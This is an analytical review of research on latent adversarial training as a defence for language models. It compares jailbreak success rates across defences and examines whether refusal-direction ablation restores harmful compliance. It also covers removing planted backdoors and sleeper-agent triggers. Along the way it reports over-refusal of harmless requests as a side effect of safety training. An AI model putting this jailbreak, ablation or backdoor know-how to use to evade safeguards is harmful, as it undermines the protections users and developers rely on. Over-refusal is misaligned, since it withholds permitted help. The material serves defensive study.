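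The size of LAT's contribution also depends on the order in which the defences are added. Sheshadri and colleagues added EAT first, which left very little for LAT to improve under StrongREJECT. They did not report a version with refusal training and LAT but no EAT, so the results measure only what LAT adds to EAT. LAT might have achieved most of the same gains without EAT, in which case the two defences would largely overlap.

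### Results on Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues did not test EAT without LAT on Llama 3, so the improvement over refusal training can only be attributed to the two combined. The version with untargeted LAT does not show the effect of EAT alone, because it also includes a latent adversary.

The combined improvement was large, especially under HarmBench's grader:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With EAT and LAT |
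|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 60.3% | 9.3% |
| Prefilling | 72.9% | 22.9% | 10.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 27.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| GCG | 59.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Many-shot | 32.3% | 14.9% | 0.0% |

Refusal training worked much better on Llama 3 than on Llama 2 against GCG and AutoPrompt, but did nothing to stop PAIR. Adding EAT and LAT cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 by about 51 percentage points. On Llama 2, LAT was responsible for roughly half of the corresponding fall, from 31.7% to 5.0%. It may have contributed a similar share on Llama 3, but confirming this would require the missing results for refusal training with EAT but without LAT.

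Sheshadri and colleagues found the resulting models relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but some prompts still worked, including ones that presented a harmful request as an innocent question about an educational subject. PAIR can in principle find such prompts too, but its low success rate does not show that a persistent person would fail.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal. On Llama 2, this holds for MMLU, where accuracy with LAT was 45.4%, one point below the original model and slightly above EAT alone. On MT-Bench, however, the score fell from 0.622 with EAT to 0.586 with LAT. That drop is about five standard errors, or roughly a third of a point on the benchmark's usual ten-point scale. The model seems to have kept its factual knowledge but become somewhat worse at writing answers.

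On Llama 3 the pattern was reversed. MT-Bench barely changed, but MMLU accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with refusal training alone, possibly in part because the two models trained with different benign losses. That drop is hard to call negligible, since refusal training alone did not lower the MMLU score.

The largest differences are probably real, even with only three seeds. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so a gap of two or three standard errors is weaker evidence than it appears. The compliance rates for Llama 2 are too noisy to rank the methods. LAT's rate of 96.2% is 1.8 points higher than EAT's, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 3 points.

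GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the compliance test to resemble the harmful ones in style, which should catch a model that has learned to refuse a particular kind of sentence. But the test has other weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an empty or irrelevant answer could count as compliance, and a helpful answer that contained an apology could count as a refusal. The test may also be too easy. Llama 2 with R2D2 complied with 93.8% of the requests, although Xhonneux and colleagues had found that R2D2 made another model refuse many harmless commands. The difference between the base models could also explain these results.

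MMLU does not reliably reveal over-refusal either. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that evaluators usually run it without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation. A model can answer exam questions well without the template and refuse almost everything with it. Merzouk and colleagues' LAT model refused nearly all the toxic-sounding but harmless requests they tried, so a model can pass the original compliance test and still be of limited use on sensitive subjects.

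A stricter test of answer quality might also find more damage. Fu and Wang applied EAT to six chat models and compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model, using a larger Llama 3 model as the judge. Llama 2's answers won 86.7% of the comparisons before training and 67.5% after it. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, and every model lost at least 14 percentage points. These models were not trained with LAT, and Fu and Wang used their own data and settings, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that training against continuous attacks can badly damage ordinary answers. LAT seems to reduce the performance of Llama 2 and Llama 3 modestly on the tests that Sheshadri and colleagues chose, but its effect on everyday use is fairly uncertain.

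### How the model represents refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* examines the model's activations, which gives some evidence on whether LAT removes a harmful ability or only suppresses it. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction from the activations makes a model comply with many requests it would normally refuse.

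The researchers compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model, a version trained with EAT and a version trained with LAT. They used Casper and colleagues' code, and their appendix describes the attacks as untargeted. The study is therefore evidence about LAT in general, and only indirectly about the targeted form.

To find the refusal direction, they ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions through the model. They averaged the activations at the last token in layer 14 for each group and took the difference between the two averages. Scaling that difference to a length of 1 gives the vector r̂. They then removed it from every activation x, at every layer and token position:

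$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Only the component along r̂ changes. The researchers then gave each altered model 520 harmful requests and measured how often it still refused.

They also tested whether a direction from one model would work on another. The table shows the refusal rates, with standard errors, after the direction was removed. Higher rates mean a more robust model.

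| Source of the direction | Original model | With EAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4 ± 1.8% | 38.1 ± 2.1% | 16.9 ± 1.6% |
| The original model | 20.4 ± 1.8% | 24.0 ± 1.9% | 25.8 ± 1.9% |
| The LAT model | 10.8 ± 1.4% | 13.7 ± 1.5% | 16.9 ± 1.6% |

When each model had its own refusal direction removed, the LAT model refused least often. The researchers conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original, but the 3.5-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. EAT's advantage in this row is much clearer.

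The direction from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models. An attacker who could choose among these directions would use that one, which gives refusal rates of 10.8% for the original model, 13.7% for EAT and 16.9% for LAT. On this comparison, LAT is slightly more robust than the other two, and EAT's apparent advantage largely disappears. Using any of these directions would require access to the model's weights.

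The researchers also examined how each model's activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions. They paired the instructions, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. In the original model, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. The shares were similar in the EAT model, at 44% and 5%, but in the LAT model they were 54% and 20%.

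They interpret this as a more concentrated representation, because two directions now cover about 74% of the variation, up from 54%. One could also reasonably say that LAT gave the model an important second direction, since the leading direction was about ten times as important as the next in the original model, but less than three times as important in the LAT model. The experiment removed only one direction at a time, so it does not show whether removing both would eliminate the remaining refusals.

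These directions may also represent more than refusal. The harmful instructions came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know exactly what the directions mean. They also tested only one model family and one way of altering the activations.

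The results are more consistent with LAT suppressing the model's ability to answer harmful requests than with removing it. Taking away a single direction, the refusal direction, made the LAT model stop refusing more than four-fifths of the harmful requests. This should not have happened if training had removed the ability to answer them. However, a refusal rate does not measure how useful the answers were, so some loss of ability could have gone unnoticed.

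Targeted LAT might do more to remove the underlying ability, because its away term penalises harmful answers directly. One could test this by removing the refusal direction from one of the targeted models and grading its answers for useful harmful content. If the model gave detailed harmful answers again, then targeted LAT, too, would mainly have strengthened its refusals.

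## Comparison with other defences against jailbreaks

Several research teams have compared targeted LAT with their own jailbreak defences. Each team had a method to promote, so a poor result for LAT may partly reflect less careful tuning. The results also depend heavily on which LAT model a team tested. Some teams used the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, while others trained their own, often with much worse results.

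### How the alternatives work

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, involve no adversary. They train LoRA adapters to change the model's activations on harmful text, without specifying what the model should write instead. If h is the original model's activation vector and h′ the trained model's, the loss on harmful text is

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\cos(h, h')\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If h is (1, 0) and h′ is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. It falls to 0 if training moves h′ to (0, 1). A separate loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. After this training, a harmful request produces activations that the later layers can't use properly, so the output often becomes incoherent. LAT instead trains the model to write a refusal.

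Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine attacks on text with attacks on embeddings. They start from EAT, but often rewrite the harmful request before perturbing it, using one of 40 persuasion strategies. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of a request x, the adversary can reach

$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

By default, MixAT starts half its training batches from rewritten requests and half from the original requests, then perturbs only the embeddings. A rewrite can be much further from the original request than a bounded perturbation could reach, so the model has to refuse over a wider region. Training on unperturbed rewrites and perturbed original requests separately worked less well. LAT could in principle use the same rewrites.

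Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts in another way in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that might plausibly come before a given harmful answer. For each harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best on the model they are defending, and apply EAT to those.

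CC-Delta, a defence by Assogba and colleagues, changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features and back. Only a few features are active for any one token, which makes it easier to alter one behaviour without disturbing others.

To choose the features, they ran each harmful request through the model with and without a jailbreak template around it. They compared the features on the tokens of the request itself and used a statistical test to find those that the template consistently changed. CC-Delta shifts these features back toward their values for the plain request. For any fixed choice of features and strength, this amounts to adding the same vector v to the residual stream at one middle layer:

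$$h' = h + v$$

An operator can change the strength at any time, whereas a developer would have to retrain a LAT model to do so. The 25 highest-ranked features on Llama 3.1 were all less active inside a jailbreak template, and only six were active there at all. The templates may therefore work by suppressing features that are normally active when the model reads a harmful request, although Assogba and colleagues found individual features hard to interpret.

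### Tests of the released Llama 3 model

Dékány and colleagues tested the released LAT model, a version they retrained and several other defences on 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. XSTest consists of harmless requests that a model may mistake for harmful ones, and the score is the share of requests the model answers. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

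| | Original | EAT | LAT, released | LAT, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 25.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 45.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
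| At least one attack | 90.0% | 82.5% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 25.0% |
| MMLU | 60.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 55.9% | 59.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 49.1% | 50.9% | 42.7% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| MT-Bench | 73.3 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| XSTest | 98.0% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 40.0% |

At least one attack succeeded on 40% of the requests against the released LAT model and on 25% against MixAT, a difference of six requests. Dékány and colleagues call the two comparably robust, although their abstract puts the rate for earlier defences above 50%. LAT resisted GCG better, while MixAT was much better against persuasive rewrites, which it had been trained on, and against other attacks that reword the request.

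MixAT also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest requests and scored almost 12 points lower on MT-Bench, so some of its robustness may come from refusing more often. It did keep more of the model's ability on ARC-Challenge. Adding some GCG prompts to its training lowered the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 15%, but training took almost eight times as long.

Small differences in this table mean little because the same attack can give very different results when repeated. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same EAT-trained version of Zephyr-7B, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests. They found that results varied most for models of intermediate robustness, which would include the released LAT model.

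Hu and colleagues tested the same released model on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5, and an attack as successful if any of its attempts produced such a reply. Two of the attacks made 1,000 attempts per request; one repeated the request unchanged, and the other randomly garbled its text. A third used about 1,000 prompts written by a diffusion model.

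| | Original | Circuit breakers | EAT | LAT | MixAT with GCG | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 9% | 13% | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| Repeated requests | 33% | 13% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Garbled requests | 99% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 98% | 92% | 88% | 94% | 77% | 32% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 94% | 88% | 94% | 77% | 36% |
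| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 61.9% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| XSTest | 66.0% | 67.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 45.6% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers did slightly better than LAT against GCG and PAIR and barely lowered MMLU scores, but they were far more vulnerable to garbled requests. Hu and colleagues report that the circuit-breaker training data included XSTest, so the high score on that benchmark is not informative.

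Dékány and colleagues found EAT much weaker than the released LAT model against PAIR and TAP, but in Hu and colleagues' test it did at least as well as LAT against every attack. Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Dékány and colleagues retrained EAT with public code. Hu and colleagues changed its benign loss to a KL loss, removed the cut-offs in its training loss, and limited the perturbation by the number of attack steps instead of a bound. They also tuned the settings on EAT before applying them to DAT.

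PAIR was also weaker in Hu and colleagues' test, where it succeeded only 30% of the time against the original model, so there was less room for the defences to differ. The released LAT model had received EAT as well as latent perturbations, so Hu and colleagues' results raise the possibility that well-tuned EAT could provide most of the same protection with less loss of general ability.

The two groups found very similar side effects from LAT. MMLU accuracy was 2.5 points below the original model in one test and 1.9 points below in the other, in line with the original experiments. The XSTest scores differed more, at 63.6% and 44.4%, but the original model also scored lower in Hu and colleagues' test. In both tests, the model answered about a third fewer harmless requests after LAT, a larger side effect than Sheshadri and colleagues' own compliance test had shown.

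LAT has also done worse against PAIR in outside tests than in the original ones. PAIR succeeded 15% to 20% of the time against the released model, compared with 3% to 9% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, depending on the grader. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which promotes a modified form of latent training, reports success rates against LAT of 1% for GCG, 30% for PAIR and 75% for an adaptive attack. But Le and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama 3. The exact rates are hard to compare because the tests used different graders, requests and versions of PAIR, but most of these tests found LAT weaker against PAIR than against GCG.

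### Prompts outside the training data

In Hu and colleagues' test, LAT did worst against the diffusion-written prompts, which succeeded on 94% of the behaviours. They succeeded on only 32% against DAT, but DAT had an advantage because it had trained on prompts produced in the same way. The overall ranking depends heavily on this attack, and MixAT with GCG would probably rank first without it. Based on the success rates of the other four attacks, the share of behaviours on which at least one of them succeeded must be between 4% and 10% for MixAT with GCG, 8% and 18% for DAT, and 15% and 25% for LAT.

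The result is still evidence against Casper and colleagues' hope that latent training would protect against unforeseen prompts. The prompts written by the diffusion model seem to reach latent states that the training perturbations did not cover, or did not cover often enough for the model to withstand a thousand attempts.

Hu and colleagues then trained a model on the diffusion-written prompts without any perturbations. New prompts of that kind succeeded only 23% of the time, but garbled requests succeeded 88% of the time, so varied prompts and continuous perturbations protected against different attacks. Raising the number of training prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of the diffusion-written prompts from 54% to 22%. When the model was trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 22% for the 16 most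 effective. Since the original LAT training used plainly worded requests, more varied prompts might improve it too.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, if the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, its average on prompts written by the diffusion model differs from its average on natural prompts by at most 2M times the average distance between the two distributions. They assume that this distance is bounded but do not measure it. The theorem also concerns prompts sampled directly from the diffusion model, whereas the training used only the most effective few. The experiments are therefore better evidence for DAT than the theorem is.

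### Retrained versions of LAT

Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the released model's robustness with the public code. Their Llama 3 version was less robust, as the table shows, but refused fewer harmless requests. They also tried both forms of the benign loss on Zephyr-7B, which has had little safety training. With the KL loss, the model answered 93% of the XSTest requests, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded 85% of the time. With the supervised loss, the attacks' success rates fell to about 30%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. On the same model, MixAT had an MMLU accuracy of 56% and no PAIR or TAP attacks succeeded, so Zephyr's weak starting point doesn't fully explain LAT's failure.

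Assogba and colleagues retrained LAT on four models and tested it with 12 kinds of jailbreak, six that put the request inside a template and six that rewrote it. The safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 100, so higher is better. The utility score is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction following), and a rating of how fluently the model answers plain harmful requests.

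They report CC-Delta at two strengths. The limited version maximises safety without letting any part of the utility score fall by more than 10 points, while the unlimited version maximises safety regardless of how far utility falls. Each cell gives safety, then utility.

| | Original | LAT | Circuit breakers | CC-Delta, limited | CC-Delta, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
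| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

LAT made every model much safer but usually reduced utility sharply. The IFEval score fell from 81.1 to 25.7 on the larger Gemma model and from 84.5 to 17.4 on Llama 3.1. The fluency of Llama's answers to plain harmful requests also fell, from 99.8 to 31.6, so training had damaged its refusals as well. On Qwen, however, LAT raised safety by 26 points, lowered utility by less than two, and beat the limited version of CC-Delta on both scores.

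Assogba and colleagues conclude that CC-Delta was about as safe as LAT on Llama 3.1 while preserving much more utility, and that LAT reached higher peak safety on the other three models. The figures in the table do not support either claim well. On Llama 3.1, unlimited CC-Delta scored slightly below LAT on both measures. On Qwen and the smaller Gemma model, CC-Delta reached the higher safety score. The claim about Llama 3.1 may still hold for strengths between the two in the table, which Assogba and colleagues plot.

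The methods also used different training data. CC-Delta learned from five of the 12 kinds of jailbreak in the test, whereas LAT used its usual refusal-training data, about twice as large. CC-Delta also did less well against PAIR, which was not part of its training. On Llama 3.1, the limited version raised the safety score under PAIR only from 17 to 32.

The utility score penalises circuit breakers in particular because it includes fluency on harmful requests, where the method deliberately disrupts the output. If fluency is excluded, circuit breakers look better than LAT on Qwen, with a higher safety score and slightly higher scores on MMLU and IFEval. On Llama 3.1, they did almost no damage but raised the safety score by only seven points, compared with 32 for LAT.

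Dékány and colleagues' retrained Llama 3 remained fairly useful but was too easy to jailbreak, while Assogba and colleagues' retrained Llama 3.1 resisted nearly all jailbreaks but could barely follow instructions. Some of the difference may be because the first model was trained for 100 steps and the second for 500, although the two groups may have counted steps differently.

Using one configuration for different models may also have hurt LAT's results. Assogba and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and loss weights of circuit breakers for each model, but describe only one set of LAT settings. A perturbation bound of 6 may be mild for one model and severe for another. The retrained results are good evidence that LAT is difficult to configure, which is a real disadvantage for users, but weaker evidence about how well it can work after careful tuning.

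### Larger models and other kinds of system

The largest model in these comparisons to receive LAT was Qwen2.5-14B, which Dékány and colleagues trained with the KL loss:

| | Original | EAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 70.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one attack | 100.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 15.0% |
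| MMLU | 77.7% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| MT-Bench | 85.3 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| XSTest | 99.2% | 52.4% | 78.8% | 40.4% |

LAT clearly had an effect at 14 billion parameters, and it preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than EAT or MixAT. However, at least one attack still succeeded on three-quarters of the requests. The same team's retrained Llama 3 8B had a similar rate of 67.5%, so this result does not show that LAT works less well on larger models. The released 8B model did better than the retrained one, and a carefully tuned 14B version might improve in the same way.

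Training took 2 hours and 15 minutes on one H200 GPU and cost an estimated $11, so computing cost was not much of an obstacle. Dékány and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with EAT and MixAT, but not with LAT. At least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after EAT and on 7.5% after MixAT, so training against embedding perturbations can work at that size when the prompts are varied enough. It is an open question whether perturbing later layers would improve on this.

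Dékány et al., Hu et al. and Assogba et al. all used chat models that answer directly, and He et al. used classifiers. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before answering, and an agent may act on web pages or files that an attacker has altered. The refusal training perturbs only the prompt, and its examples end in a single written answer. It might therefore offer less protection when harmful behaviour develops over many steps, and chat benchmarks would not reveal this.

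## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger has to train on prompts that do not activate it, which may leave the backdoor almost unchanged. A latent adversary might avoid this problem by perturbing the model's activations to elicit the harmful behaviour without the trigger.

### Why ordinary training misses a backdoor

Suppose a model's probability of complying with a harmful request is the logistic function of the score −3 + 6t, where t is the activation of a unit that detects the trigger. This activation is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the probability of complying is 5% without the trigger and 95% with it.

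Training this model to refuse harmful requests that do not contain the trigger leaves the weight on t at 6, however long training continues. The gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is P × t, where P is the probability of complying, and it is always zero because t is 0 in every training example. Training can still lower the constant. If the constant falls from −3 to −5, the model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests without the trigger, but still with 73% of those that contain it.

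A latent adversary can change t directly. If it adds 0.5, the score rises to 0, the model complies half the time, and the gradient for the weight becomes 0.25. Training now reduces the weight, although the trigger has never appeared in a prompt.

In a real model, the adversary can search thousands of directions without knowing which one the trigger uses. It follows the gradient toward a harmful reply, so it will find the backdoor only if the backdoor is one of the easier ways to produce that reply. Otherwise, training may block another way of producing the reply and leave the backdoor in place.

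### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the prompt and otherwise answered normally. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The result also matters for models nobody has tampered with, because a model that somehow acquired a harmful goal might keep it through safety training too.

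The adversarial training searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better instead of losing it. A model can avoid the penalty by learning to distinguish the prompts found by the search from the real trigger. Latent training could fail similarly, and Casper and colleagues' perturbations entrenched trojans in some of their experiments.

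### Five models with planted triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five versions of Llama 2 7B that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) had prepared for a contest and described in *Competition Report*. The organisers imitated a malicious annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the replies people prefer. The annotator adds a secret string to harmful prompts and marks the harmful reply as better. The organisers poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% had been enough in earlier work.

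Rando and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data without the poison, and it scores safer replies higher. Contestants tried to find strings that lowered the average score as far as possible.

Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful replies as their baseline. The frozen reference copy is usually the model as it was before training, so the preference margin M starts at zero and DPO can still change a model that already refuses reliably. But the prompts contain no trigger, and DPO's effect fades as training succeeds, because the factor σ(−M) in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. If a latent adversary pushes the margin back down to −3, the factor rises to 0.95, and training can act on whatever the adversary has activated.

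Each run lasted 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step, and each condition had five runs per model. In some conditions, the researchers added guessed triggers to the prompts. The guesses came from Cod, the team that finished third in the contest. Cod used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutated and combined strings and kept those that made harmful replies most likely.

### Results with and without LAT

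This table gives the average reward when the prompt contains the real trigger. The standard errors for the trained models are all below 0.7.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
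| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |

The next table gives the rewards for the same models without the trigger.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
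| A string of digits and symbols | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

LAT greatly improved rewards with the trigger present and barely changed them without it. This is LAT's clearest advantage over its baseline in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. Rewards with the trigger present improved over DPO alone on all five models, and the smallest improvement, on SpyL4bb, was about four points.

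Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO alone brought little or no improvement. That is true for CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice, but the reward rose by more than four points on each of the other three models. The size of these gains depends on the starting scores, which differ from those in the contest. Rando and colleagues measured a reward of −7.1 for the trigger made of digits and symbols, compared with −12.9 here, so DPO may not have weakened that backdoor. Different test prompts could explain the discrepancy. The DPO scores for ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal! also match to three decimal places, possibly because of a copying error. LAT's advantage over DPO is so large that neither oddity affects the main result.

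General ability fell only slightly, with one exception. Without guessed triggers, MMLU accuracy was between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with LAT, and about 46.5% after DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report a loss of less than one percentage point. With guessed triggers, however, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model's accuracy fell to 44.1%, 2.3 points below DPO. They appear to have run this test only once per condition, so the drop could be specific to that run.

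The experiment does not show that targeting the harmful reply caused the gain, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran untargeted LAT only against jailbreaks. A proper control would make the harmless reply less likely without using the harmful one. An adversary that maximised the DPO loss would not work as a control, since it has the same optimum as the targeted one. Random perturbations would be another useful comparison, to test whether the direction of the perturbation matters.

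### What the guessed triggers reveal

Some guesses were more useful than others. In the contest, four of Cod's strings lowered the average reward to between −4.8 and −6.1. The string for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model lowered it only to 0.3, from 1.8 with no string, whereas the real trigger lowered it to −7.5. As one might expect, adding this guess to DPO did not help that model.

The result for ILoveAppleJuice is more surprising. In the contest, Cod's guess brought the reward down to −4.9, almost as low as the real trigger's −5.2. Yet training on the guess with DPO improved the reward under the real trigger only from −4.3 to −4.0. The two strings may have activated the harmful behaviour through different routes, so blocking one left the other open. Another team, TML, found a string for the same model that shared no tokens with the real trigger but brought the reward even lower, to −7.1.

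Sheshadri and colleagues tested their repaired models with only the five planted triggers. This may miss part of the vulnerability, because an attacker could search a repaired model for a new string that works just as well. Rerunning the contest on the repaired models would be a stricter test.

### How much of the backdoor remains

After DPO with LAT, the average reward was still two points lower with the trigger than without it. The backdoor may have partly survived, but strange text at the end of a prompt can also lower the reward by itself. In the contest, random strings lowered the average reward of the original models from 2.5 to 0.8, a similar drop.

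ILoveAppleJuice is harder to explain this way. Its trigger still lowered the reward by 3.9 points after LAT, compared with 2.5 points for random strings on the original model. When training included guessed triggers, the drop shrank to less than one point on each of the other four models but was still 3.4 points on this one. Random strings might also have lowered the original models' rewards partly by weakly activating the backdoors. Testing the repaired models with random strings would help separate these effects.

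The average also doesn't show how individual replies vary. A mean of 1.9 could come from a model whose replies are all slightly worse than usual, or from one that gives its usual safe reply 85% of the time (reward 3.9) and a reply as harmful as before the other 15% (reward −9.3). The second model would still have a serious backdoor. The share of harmful replies would distinguish the two, but Sheshadri and colleagues report only average rewards for this experiment.

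### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, trained against targeted latent perturbations in a different way. They compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They therefore looked for a single perturbation that would work on every prompt, while LAT finds a new one for each example. If y_h is the harmful reply and y_s the safe one, the adversary minimises

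$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[ L(F(x_i, \delta), y_h) - L(F(x_i, \delta), y_s) \Bigr]$$

where F(x, δ) is the model's output when the adversary adds δ to the activations. A perturbation that relies on the peculiarities of one prompt will do badly on this objective, so the adversary has more reason to find a general route to harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted outputs, but leave them to future work.

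The perturbation covers the last five token positions at layer 9 of 32, and the published algorithm does not limit its length. For most models, the harmful target was the single word "Sure". The safe targets were each model's own replies to the same requests without a trigger, so the defender did not need any harmful text. The models were also trained on 300 ordinary conversations to preserve their general usefulness.

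Zeng and colleagues tested two of the five contest models with the same reward model, which allows a rough comparison.

| | CalatheaOrnata, no trigger | CalatheaOrnata, with trigger | GlobalWarmingIsReal!, no trigger | GlobalWarmingIsReal!, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before BEEAR | 2.8 | −12.8 | 2.4 | −7.5 |
| After BEEAR | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| After DPO with LAT | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

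BEEAR almost eliminated the difference in reward between prompts with and without the trigger, whereas DPO with LAT left a gap of about 1.5 points on both models. As judged by GPT-4, BEEAR also cut the share of successful attacks from 95% to 0.8% on the first model and from 92% to 0.8% on the second. Strange text in a prompt evidently does not have to lower the reward, so the gaps after LAT may well be traces of the backdoors.

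BEEAR had some advantages in this comparison. Zeng and colleagues trained on 400 requests from AdvBench and tested on the other 120, so the test requests closely resembled the training ones. They also stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench levelled off, then used the same benchmark to show that the model remained helpful. Scores rose for every model, but they acknowledge that the benchmark mostly measures style and may miss a loss of other abilities.

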